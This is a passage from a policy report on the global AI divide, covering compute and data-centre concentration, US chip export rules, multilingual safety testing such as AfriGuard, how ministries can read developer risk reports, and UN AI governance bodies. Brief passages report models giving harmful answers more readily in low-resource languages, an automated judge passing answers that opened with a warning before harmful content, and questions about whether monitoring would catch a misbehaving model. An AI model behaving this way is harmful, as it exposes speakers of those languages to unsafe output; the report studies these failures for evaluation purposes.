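(75% ÷ 0.35 billion) ÷ (10% ÷ 6.5 billion) ≈ 140

The United States has about 20 times as much compute per person as China and about 140 times as much as the world outside these two countries.

Epoch AI has since retired the list and now uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for everyone else, which nearly halves the gap per person.

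| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else | US lead over everyone else, per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 140 times |
| AI compute traced through trade and production data, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% | 75 times |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 | 84 times |

The newer estimate is probably better, because a chip can show up in customs records even if its owner never discloses it. But customs records don't accurately count smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts both rented and smuggled chips and concludes that China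 can use about an eighth of the world's compute.

"Everyone else" also ranges from Japan, France and the United Arab Emirates to countries with no AI data centre, so Kenya's gap is much wider than the average. About three in ten people live in Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, but *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that these regions together receive less than 4% of new data centre capacity of all kinds.

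### What a country can do with the chips on its soil

Only some data centres can train a large model, because training needs many advanced chips with fast connections between them. Older chips may be good enough to run a finished model. A team at Oxford therefore took a census of public clouds, the data centres where anyone can rent computing power, and recorded which kinds of AI chips the providers offer and where.

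*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (Cruzes, 2026) summarises how the census sorts countries into three groups. Countries in the "Compute North" have the chips to develop AI. Those in the "Compute South" can mainly run models that others have trained. Those in the "Compute Desert" have no meaningful AI compute, so a hospital there has to send its patients' data abroad to use a large model in the cloud.

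The census deliberately leaves out government supercomputers and clusters that companies build for their own use. Cloud providers also advertise which chips they offer in a country but rarely how many. Two countries in the Compute North could therefore differ enormously in the AI models they can train.

Even a country in the Compute North may not control its data centres. A government has authority over what happens on its territory, but the United States and China also have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined who operates 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. They searched for projects in 193 countries, found some in 123, and took the details from news articles, government announcements and industry reports.

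| Who operates the data centres | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic operators in other countries | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign operators | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run less than a fifth of the projects, but those projects make up almost half of the total value. Richardson and colleagues use investment as a stand-in for computing power, since few projects publish their chip counts. The biggest weakness in the data is the last row, which covers projects without a known operator. But even if domestic organisations ran all of these, they would still account for less than half of the total value.

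The data end in the third quarter of 2024 and probably understate China's role. They also show only which governments could claim authority, and a claim may fail if the company resists or the host country objects. Still, a government that pays for a local data centre to become independent of the US government may not gain that independence if an American company runs it.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government that wants to rent a lot of compute will usually have to deal with one of these companies, wherever the chips are.

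### Who makes the models and the chips

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. Companies made 91% of these notable models. Deciding which models are notable takes judgement, and a model that matters a great deal to Swahili speakers might not attract enough attention to qualify. The count also gives a model that cost a few million dollars the same weight as one that cost a billion. China made a third of the notable models with a much smaller share of the chips, so a country's output of notable models doesn't depend only on compute.

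Some of the companies that the whole industry depends on are outside the United States and China. A single supplier has at least 80% of the world market at several steps in making AI chips. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and the American company Nvidia designs them. The three largest companies together have more than 60% of the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. The top three in cloud computing also have more than 60% of their market, as do the top three in selling access to large AI models over the internet.

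This concentration lets suppliers charge high prices, and it gives a few governments, including those of the Netherlands and Taiwan, some power to cut off other countries. The Panel also points out that developers increasingly need frontier models to build the next generation, so a country that loses access may fall behind in research too.

### Where the specialists are

Expertise is harder to count than chips, and the figures on it are older. Much of the gap in expertise begins long before university. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries can't read and understand a simple text by the age of ten. Many of the leading degree programmes in AI are in the United States and Britain and taught in English. Universities in poorer countries have added AI courses, but many still lack computing resources, up-to-date curricula and specialised teachers.

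Many graduates then leave for rich countries, where companies offer higher salaries and better resources. The United States attracts the largest share of elite researchers. Okolo and Raji cite a 2023 estimate by the think tank MacroPolo that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad. The figure predates most of the recent AI boom and includes researchers from rich countries, so it doesn't measure how many specialists poorer countries have lost. It also leaves out the engineers who adapt existing models for a bank or a ministry, who may matter more to most countries than elite researchers do.

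China holds 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%, although American institutions produce more notable models. Patent counts are evidently a poor guide to who can build frontier AI, but on this measure, as on the others, the remaining countries have little. Okolo and Raji do see AI hubs emerging in some of those countries, in cities such as Bangalore, Lagos, São Paulo and Jakarta.

According to the Panel, most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in technology and adapt their rules. A ministry in a poor country has to compete for the same specialists with less money. The shortage makes it harder for a country to assess foreign models and to make ordinary purchases. Officials who can't tell whether a vendor's system works in their language may pay for one that doesn't.

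Language is a barrier because models learn from text, and most languages have little of it in digital form. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test models for only a small fraction of them. The Panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages now have enough speakers, data and digital infrastructure to be meaningfully included in AI systems. Many of the remaining languages have few speakers, so the share of people left out is smaller than the share of languages left out. But someone still has to pay for the datasets and tests needed to include the languages that are ready.

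Speakers of languages with little digital text also get less protection, because models produce unsafe answers more readily in those languages than in English. Safeguards may not fit local conditions either. The Panel gives the example of a filter designed around English-language bank fraud, which could easily miss an AI-powered scam in East Africa that targets mobile money accounts in a local language.

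### How the gaps sustain each other

A university without a computing cluster can't run the experiments that would keep its best researchers at home. Once they leave, few people remain who could train students or run a cluster if the university got one. Buying chips without hiring people would therefore waste much of the money, while people trained where there are no chips may mostly end up working for foreign companies.

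Electricity is another obstacle. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the servers in the earlier examples' 100,000-chip cluster would need about 128 megawatts. Cooling and other equipment add to this. According to Syed and colleagues, a new data centre run by a large cloud company might need 1.2 times the power of its servers, while a typical business data centre in a hot climate needs 1.8 times the power of its servers. For this cluster, the totals would be about 153 and 230 megawatts. With the same grid supply, the more efficient site can run 50% more chips.

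A $300 million American investment in African data centres created 31.3 megawatts of capacity. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, and a government that gives power to a data centre has to explain why they should wait. Bangladesh's grid reaches nearly everyone but is unreliable, so a data centre there also needs diesel generators. Kenya's electricity is much cleaner, and Syed and colleagues calculate that the same computing cluster would emit about seven times as much carbon dioxide in Bangladesh as in Kenya. Clean power might attract investors to Kenya, but a data centre there would still need funding for chips.

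Poorer countries usually pay more to borrow, too. Based on the 2025 price of a small cluster, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion. If a buyer repaid this over five years, the payments would be about $720 million a year at an illustrative interest rate of 5%, and about $930 million at 15%. The buyer paying the higher rate would need almost 30% more income from the same machines, and would have less time to earn it if power cuts kept shutting them down.

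Chips are scarce even for buyers with money. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, says chip production is limiting how fast companies can build data centres, and warns that rising prices may shut out researchers in the United States. If American universities need public money to keep up, universities in Kenya or Bangladesh will find it much harder to do so.

### Who is allowed to buy chips

The United States also decides who may buy advanced chips. It can do this even for chips made in Taiwan, because its export rules cover foreign products that rely on American technology. Since October 2022 it has used these rules mainly against China.

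In January 2025 the Biden administration extended US export controls to the whole world with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have capped exports of computing power to most countries (Egan 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*) and restricted exports of some model weights. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally rescind most of the rule until 19 November 2026.

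The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new restrictions in the regulation that rescinded it. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department.) Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because the bureau fears that buyers there will pass them on to China. Customers with headquarters in the United States can be exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Brazilian company that wants to build a data centre in São Paulo has to wait for Washington's permission, while an American competitor may be able to import the same chips without a licence. This will probably increase the American share that Richardson and colleagues measured.

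The bureau's concern about smuggling has some basis. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. But the licences also burden buyers who have nothing to do with smuggling.

The new rule also makes it harder for data centres in other countries to earn money from Chinese customers. If a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than the computing power of about 750 H100s, anyone who knowingly supplies it with advanced chips needs a licence. BIS (2026) describes this as a way to stop companies from using rented chips to get around existing restrictions. The rule removes a likely source of income for a country that hoped to finance its first large data centre by renting part of it to a Chinese company.

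The United States has both tightened and eased its controls on chip exports to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved some chips from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. Overall, though, the controls seem to have held China back. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said that the bans on advanced chips, rather than money, have been his company's problem.

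For most countries, access now depends on their relations with the United States. A US deal with the United Arab Emirates in May 2025 would let it import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, almost 15 times as many as India had deployed in its whole national AI programme. Egan, of CNAS, wants the United States to make more such partnerships, but she would keep frontier training in America and its closest allies and offer other partners "subfrontier" computing power. Even this friendlier policy would deliberately keep most countries behind. Kenya doesn't need a licence under any of these lists, so its main obstacles are still a lack of money, electricity and skilled people.

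### Use spreads faster than development

These figures mostly describe who can build AI. Far more people can use it, because anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use a model that their country could not have trained. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The Panel reports that more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, a number the internet took about 15 years to reach.

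Building a model of a given quality also takes less computing power over time. Egan cites an estimate that better methods halve the necessary compute about every eight months, close to the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues use. India's programme has 34,381 AI chips. If they were all as fast as H100s and worked as one cluster, then after about a year of such progress they could train as much in 100 days as 100,000 chips can now. But 14 cloud providers share the chips, many customers need them for other work, and the leaders will also make progress during that year.

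DeepSeek released R1 little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, a model of about the same ability. A capable company with enough chips can evidently catch up quickly. DeepSeek also published the weights, so a ministry can run the model without sending its data abroad. This suggests that the compute divide matters less for users than for developers.

Use is also unequal, and the Panel finds that the Global South lags far behind. Okolo and Raji report that only 27% of people in low-income countries and 37% in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. An app can't reach people who are offline, however good or cheap it is. Mobile broadband in Bangladesh averages 9.2 megabits a second, compared with 64.2 worldwide. That is fast enough to chat with a model in text, but slow for sending it video or large files.

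A lack of skills keeps people from using AI even where they have an internet connection. About a third of teachers said in 2024 that they used AI, and those who didn't most often cited a lack of knowledge and skills. Researchers also know least about the places where AI might help most, because most studies of its economic effects cover rich countries, large companies and formal jobs. These studies rarely include people like a street trader in Lagos who uses a chatbot to write to suppliers.

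The number of weekly users also doesn't measure how much computing power each person gets. Someone who asks a free chatbot one question counts the same as a programmer in California whose AI agents run all day. If companies in rich countries run more and more agents, the gap in what people can do with AI could widen even as the gap in user numbers closes.

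## Can countries with few specialists make use of what is disclosed?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most UN member states can't inspect or audit the AI systems they depend on. More disclosure would not change that by itself. Anyone who speaks the right language and has a paid account with the developer can check some claims about a model, but even a government with plenty of experts can't check others, because only the developer can provide the evidence.

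### One report arrives at a ministry

In a February 2026 risk report covering Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, Anthropic called the danger from automated AI research very low, but it failed to convince METR. A communications ministry that receives this report might have lawyers and a few IT staff, but nobody who has ever evaluated an AI model.

The officials could first check the list of Anthropic's models near the end to see whether the report covers the one their government uses. They would also notice that Anthropic had redacted an appendix. Assessing the evidence would be harder. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the tests Anthropic used to judge this danger, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees, as METR pointed out in its review. Any official can see that the survey was small and that the respondents work for the company. To find out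 whether the employees were right, someone would have to question them and look at how they use the model.

| What the ministry wants to know | Staff it would need | Compute | Access | Can it check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the report cover our model? | Anyone who reads English | None | The public report | Yes |
| Does the model refuse dangerous requests in our language? | Native speakers and someone to design the test | None of its own | A paid account | Yes, with some training |
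| How long a software task can the model finish? | Engineers who can build and run the tasks | Rented servers and heavy use of the model | A paid account | Not itself, but it can read METR's estimates |
| How much does the model speed up AI research? | AI researchers | Possibly a research cluster | Anthropic's staff and internal data | No |
| Would Anthropic's monitoring catch a misbehaving model? | AI and security specialists | Little | Internal records and the unredacted report | No |
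| Are the weights safe from thieves? | Security specialists | None | The company's systems and premises | No |

Hiring specialists would help the ministry answer the second and third questions. It would also need Anthropic's permission to answer the last three, as would a ministry in Berlin. METR had that permission, at least in part.

The easiest thing the ministry can do is read METR's review next to the company's report. An official with no technical training can see that the two disagree and ask the vendor why before signing a contract. This takes a few days of somebody's time and is a real use of disclosure, though it isn't verification.

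### Safeguards in local languages

The language test deserves most of a small ministry's effort, because developers have little reason to run it for every country. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and isiZulu. For each language, they had an AI model write roughly 500 scenarios set in a country where people speak it, each with two harmful and two harmless requests. Native speakers labelled the requests and corrected the machine translations. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then scored answers from 0 to 100 on how well they handled the risk and how well they used the language.

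| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The top two models are available only through their developers. The other three have open weights, and they lose about 19 to 44 points outside English, even AfriqueQwen, which its makers adapted to African languages. So a ministry that runs its own model to avoid depending on a foreign company may end up with much weaker safeguards. (The judge comes from the same company as the top-scoring model, which is a reason not to make too much of small differences at the top. It can hardly explain a gap of 44 points.)

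The language scores also help evaluators interpret safety results. Azime and colleagues often found that a model failed to help with a harmful request only because its answer was garbled or incomplete. An evaluator who only counts harmful answers would call such a model safe, even though it might become more dangerous as its Hausa improves.

Repeating the test takes little staff time. The test portion of the dataset has about 1,000 requests per language. If three native speakers each judge every answer, at two minutes per answer, each needs about 33 hours, less than a working week. But the dataset is public, so future developers may train on it, and the Panel warns that models can memorise the answers to published tests. A ministry would want to write some requests of its own and keep them private.

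Azime and colleagues also trained a filter that flags harmful requests in these languages. It has 270 million parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and competes with models up to 30 times its size.

AI safeguards are sometimes weaker in English than in other languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses from 61 combinations of models and settings. In 22 of the 61, the model was less safe in English than in languages with little training data. Sixteen of those 22 involved versions of xAI's Grok, so the result partly reflects one developer's models. Still, Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok was failing to understand the other languages, and that explained very little of the difference. A ministry therefore has to test the model it plans to use, because it can't estimate safety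 in other languages by subtracting a standard amount from the developer's English score.

### Harms that a standard test misses

Even a well-translated English test may test the wrong thing. At the launch of a research network in New Delhi, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman whose waters have broken. In some local languages, the phrase for this literally means "thrown away water", so a health chatbot could miss an emergency. A test built around dangerous requests would not reveal this problem, because the woman isn't asking for anything dangerous.

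Other harms come from how an institution uses a system. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe a facial recognition system in Buenos Aires that the law allowed only for finding fugitives. Court-ordered examinations showed that it had been used to run searches on more than 15,000 other people, and a court declared the system unconstitutional. They also report on their own audit of a Latin American system that used 280 variables to score 3.9 million children for risk but in practice mostly detected poverty. That audit was finished in March 2020 but never released.

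Such audits are rare. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty audits and assessments published in ten years on working AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in Telangana, India, but couldn't get access.

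Two authors who run an auditing organisation argue that a lack of money is a bigger obstacle than a lack of skills. They say skilled auditors appear where someone pays for audits, and hardly anyone with power over AI systems requires one. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion, of which about $21 million, less than half of one percent, goes to oversight. They want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of funding. Their organisation would benefit from this, but the proposal is practical because a bank can write the condition into its next loan without waiting for a treaty. It would do nothing about a frontier model that a ministry rents, because the lender has no leverage over the developer.

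### Safety institutes and their networks

Britain set up the first national AI safety institute in 2023, and several other governments followed. These institutes employ specialists who test models and advise ministers. In November 2024 a group of them formed an international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven members and place only Kenya and Singapore in the Global South. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, counts only Kenya, which seems fairer because Singapore is so rich.

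Galdon Clavell and Magaard put an institute's average budget at $10 million and its staff at a few dozen. They object that the institutes study frontier models and ignore systems already in use. Their objection is a little too sweeping, since the network has at least worked on a problem that matters to users in Nairobi. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test in ten languages, led by Singapore, with nine members taking part, including Kenya. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and had people check the answers.

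Both models handled requests in other languages almost as well as in English, within about 10 to 15%. But in Kiswahili the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of harm. The test also showed that a ministry can't rely on automated marking alone. An automated judge's ratings differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Most often, the model had opened with a warning but then given harmful information, and the judge had passed the answer because of the warning.

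Even the experts ran into differences in national law. One prompt was written on the assumption that copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* violated copyright, but the reviewers applied Canadian law, under which the poem is out of copyright. A bigger limitation is that both models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, dated from 2024, so a ministry choosing a model in 2026 could learn how to run a test but could not use the results to decide which model to buy.

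Most countries will not have an institute soon. This was the reason for founding the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which five organisations launched at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026. They are Digital Futures Lab and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras in India, ITS Rio in Brazil, the Global Center on AI Governance and the International Innovation Corps. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five projects for the first year:

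- benchmarks for AI in many languages
- a classification of harms related to gender, for use in incident reports
- guidance for governments that buy AI
- better evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs
- an evaluation of AI tools for health workers

The network also hoped to help check whether companies keep the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI commitments, announced at the same summit. In them, developers promised to share data on how people use their models and to work on multilingual tests.

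By June the network had announced a Global South AI Safety Report and planned to publish the first edition before the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027. It had also asked the UN's dialogue on AI governance to support local safety infrastructure and independent evaluation (Digital Futures Lab, *Issue #32*, 2026). These are plans and advocacy, as one might expect after four months. The guidance on buying AI could be the most useful to a ministry, because a buyer can demand test results in the local language without a treaty or law.

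Scale will be a problem for everyone. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages. Masakhane, a research community whose members helped build AfriGuard, works on 50 through its African language hub. At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned that several AI safety networks were starting at once and should coordinate. Otherwise, two networks could build the same Swahili test, duplicating work that few specialists are available to do.

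### Two older reporting systems

Governments have tried before to get countries with very different resources to report on a technical subject. Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, have asked each other for a yearly report on matters such as high-security laboratories, biodefence research and unusual disease outbreaks. Every country gets the same forms, and one with nothing to declare can tick a box to say so.

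In the mid-2000s only about a third of members sent a return, and the share didn't pass half until the early 2020s. African members have been especially unlikely to take part. A shortage of biologists can't fully explain this, because ticking a box on the form doesn't require a biologist. But an official has to consult several ministries first, and a country that sends nothing faces no penalty. Participation rose as the convention's small support unit introduced online filing and helped governments individually, while the EU and others paid for workshops. These efforts overlapped, so it is hard to say what caused the increase.

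The returns are also difficult to use. The support unit circulates them untranslated, and members have not asked it to analyse them. A small country's health ministry gets access to many technical documents, some of which it can't read. Disclosures about frontier AI could easily be just as hard to use.

The Paris Agreement on climate change requires every party to report its emissions and its progress every two years, but lets a developing country that lacks the capacity report less. Such a country may, for example, cover three greenhouse gases instead of seven. It must say where it uses this flexibility, explain what it lacks and estimate when it will improve. Outside experts review the report but may not dispute the country's need for flexibility. The poorest countries and small island states can also choose when to report.

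Developing countries can get funding to help them meet their duty to report. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, offers a country roughly half a million dollars for a report, and a separate programme has spent more than $100 million on training and data systems.

The first of these reports were due at the end of 2024. Most developed countries submitted theirs on time, compared with roughly a third of developing ones. (These are UN categories, which aren't based on income.) For developing countries, that was an improvement on 2014, when only about ten of some 150 met the first deadline of an earlier system of two-yearly reports. Funding and ten years of practice probably both helped. Funding has worked less well where a government spent the grant on consultants, who left with their knowledge once the report was done.

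Neither regime is a close match for AI. Every country has emissions to report, but very few have a frontier model. The lessons that carry over are mostly about capacity. Countries don't fill in a common form just because it is short, and training helps only if the people trained stay in their jobs.

### Who should do the reading?

An AI agreement could give every country equal duties, scale the duties to what a country can do, or have a shared body read the technical reports on everyone's behalf.

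Equal duties are simple, and no government can complain of special treatment. But they spread effort badly, because hardly any country except the United States and China has much frontier training to report. They also leave each country to interpret the results alone. If each of the UN's 193 members wanted just five evaluators, they would need 965 in total and would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

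Scaled duties make more sense. Countries with frontier developers would report on their models, and the rest would report what they are well placed to know, such as incidents, scams in local languages and failures in public services. The climate rules let a developing country decide for itself whether it needs flexibility, and the UN climate system counts China as a developing country. AI negotiators should avoid copying this feature. They could instead tie the full duties to training compute, so that the duties would apply to China regardless of how its economy is classified.

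This still doesn't help the ministry with the questions it couldn't answer about Anthropic's report. A shared body looks like the only realistic option for those. A hundred specialists in one place could read the confidential evidence once, and the developer would have far fewer recipients to worry about than if it sent the file to 193 governments. The closest existing equivalent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which one team examined four companies. The team gives readers who can't see the evidence a useful assurance that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

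However, METR is American and works by invitation, and a government in Africa or Asia has no say over what it asks. An international body would need a right of access, which the companies and their governments have so far not offered anyone. It would also need staff from many countries. The Panel suggests regional safety institutes and temporary postings of technical experts to regulators. Postings in the other direction would let a Kenyan official, for example, spend two years at the international body and come home able to question its reports.

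The shared body should not take over local testing, because a central team can't keep up with hundreds of languages or know what "thrown away water" means. A country that can afford only three or four permanent evaluators would do best to have them test the models its government uses, in its own languages, and to rely on the shared body for information about what happens inside the companies. If the country is poor, somebody else would have to pay the evaluators, and for longer than the two or three years of a typical development project.

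## Who takes part in setting international rules for AI?

In 2024, most countries had no part in the best-known international initiatives on AI. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), published by the UN's trade and development body, reports that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none of seven such initiatives. An expert group advising the UN made the count in 2024. It covered:

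- the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, both from 2019
- a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty between 2022 and 2024
- the G7 leaders' 2023 statement on the Hiroshima process
- the declaration from the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain
- a ministers' statement from the 2024 summit in Seoul

G7 members drove most of the initiatives on this list. The selection affects the result because it leaves out texts that were open to every UN member. UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024.

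The count is also out of date. In July 2026, 163 countries sent delegations to Geneva for the first UN meeting devoted to AI governance. If the count covered the UN's 193 members, only 75 of them belonged to any of the seven initiatives, so at least 88 of the countries in Geneva belonged to none.

### The Scientific Panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created that meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, together with the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It did so through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the two bodies. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, so no country went on record against it.

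The Panel's 40 members serve three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), there were more than 2,600 candidates. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China together can hold at most four seats. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

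Each year the Panel writes a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and draws on existing research. The resolution gives it no right to demand data from a company or to test a model. The Panel can therefore tell a country like Kenya only what others have already disclosed about frontier AI.

The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a comprehensive one for 2027. The preliminary report covers seven fields, from the science of AI to child safety. It warns that governments need evidence to act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. At the launch, Bengio said science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm (United Nations, 2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because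 they thought these would politicise the evidence.

A yearly report may also be too slow. The Panel found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow between threefold and eightfold between reports. The Panel will publish shorter briefs in the meantime, but the announced topics are the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work, not what the newest models can do.

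Neither body may deal with military AI, so neither can take up the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, or any question about which armed forces use frontier models. UN Secretary-General António Guterres renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons when he opened the Geneva meeting, but the delegates had no mandate to negotiate any.

### The Global Dialogue

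The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. The first session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page reports 163 delegations, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 people, but even by that count some UN members did not attend.

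The Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, had spent six months collecting views and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. These groups disagree about what the Dialogue is for. For a government whose hospitals can't use AI, that is a more immediate problem than the risk of a frontier model escaping human control, even if loss of control could eventually hurt it more.

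Afterwards the co-chairs published a summary, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page outlines. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas:

- AI holds great promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries benefit, and closing them takes sustained investment.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
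- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring everyone together.

Few governments would object to any of this, and the summary doesn't commit any government to anything. Under the resolution, the co-chairs are to draft the summary, but governments are not asked to approve it.

The co-chairs of the next session, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, have a harder task. The co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments and get them to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. During that review, in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, governments can also decide whether to keep the Panel and the Dialogue. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues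 pointed out that the Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more meeting.

### The smaller forums

Governments also discuss AI in groups that are easier to convene, and some of these include the countries that matter most for transparency. The United States and China both signed the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley summit. Governments at the Seoul summit proposed the network of safety institutes that later tested models in ten languages. Summits followed in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Each summit depended on a host's invitation, and none produced binding rules.

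The French hosts of the June 2026 G7 summit in Évian invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to a working lunch with the leaders, which was unprecedented. They also included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions. However, the G7 leaders adopted the summit's nine declarations, so a guest country such as Kenya could take part but had no vote on them.

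| Forum | Who belongs to it | What it has produced | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | A summary by the co-chairs | No |
| AI summits | Countries the host invites | Declarations and voluntary commitments | No |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | The Hiroshima code of conduct | No |
| OECD | Mostly rich democracies | AI principles and a reporting framework | No |
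| Council of Europe convention | Nine countries and the EU had signed in September 2024 | A treaty on AI, human rights and democracy | Yes, those that ratify it |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the United States | A declaration on supply chains for chips and AI | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members, led by China | A founding agreement | Members, once it is in force for them |

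The Council of Europe's convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. Its first signatories included Britain, Israel, Norway and the United States, and the EU signed for its 27 members. None of the first signatories was from Africa or Latin America.

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also names Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Five more countries, including Vietnam and Togo, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*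 (2026).

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *Roundup*, 2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry said that the organisation had 38 founding members, that China was the first to ratify, and that the ministry was still working to get the organisation operating (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

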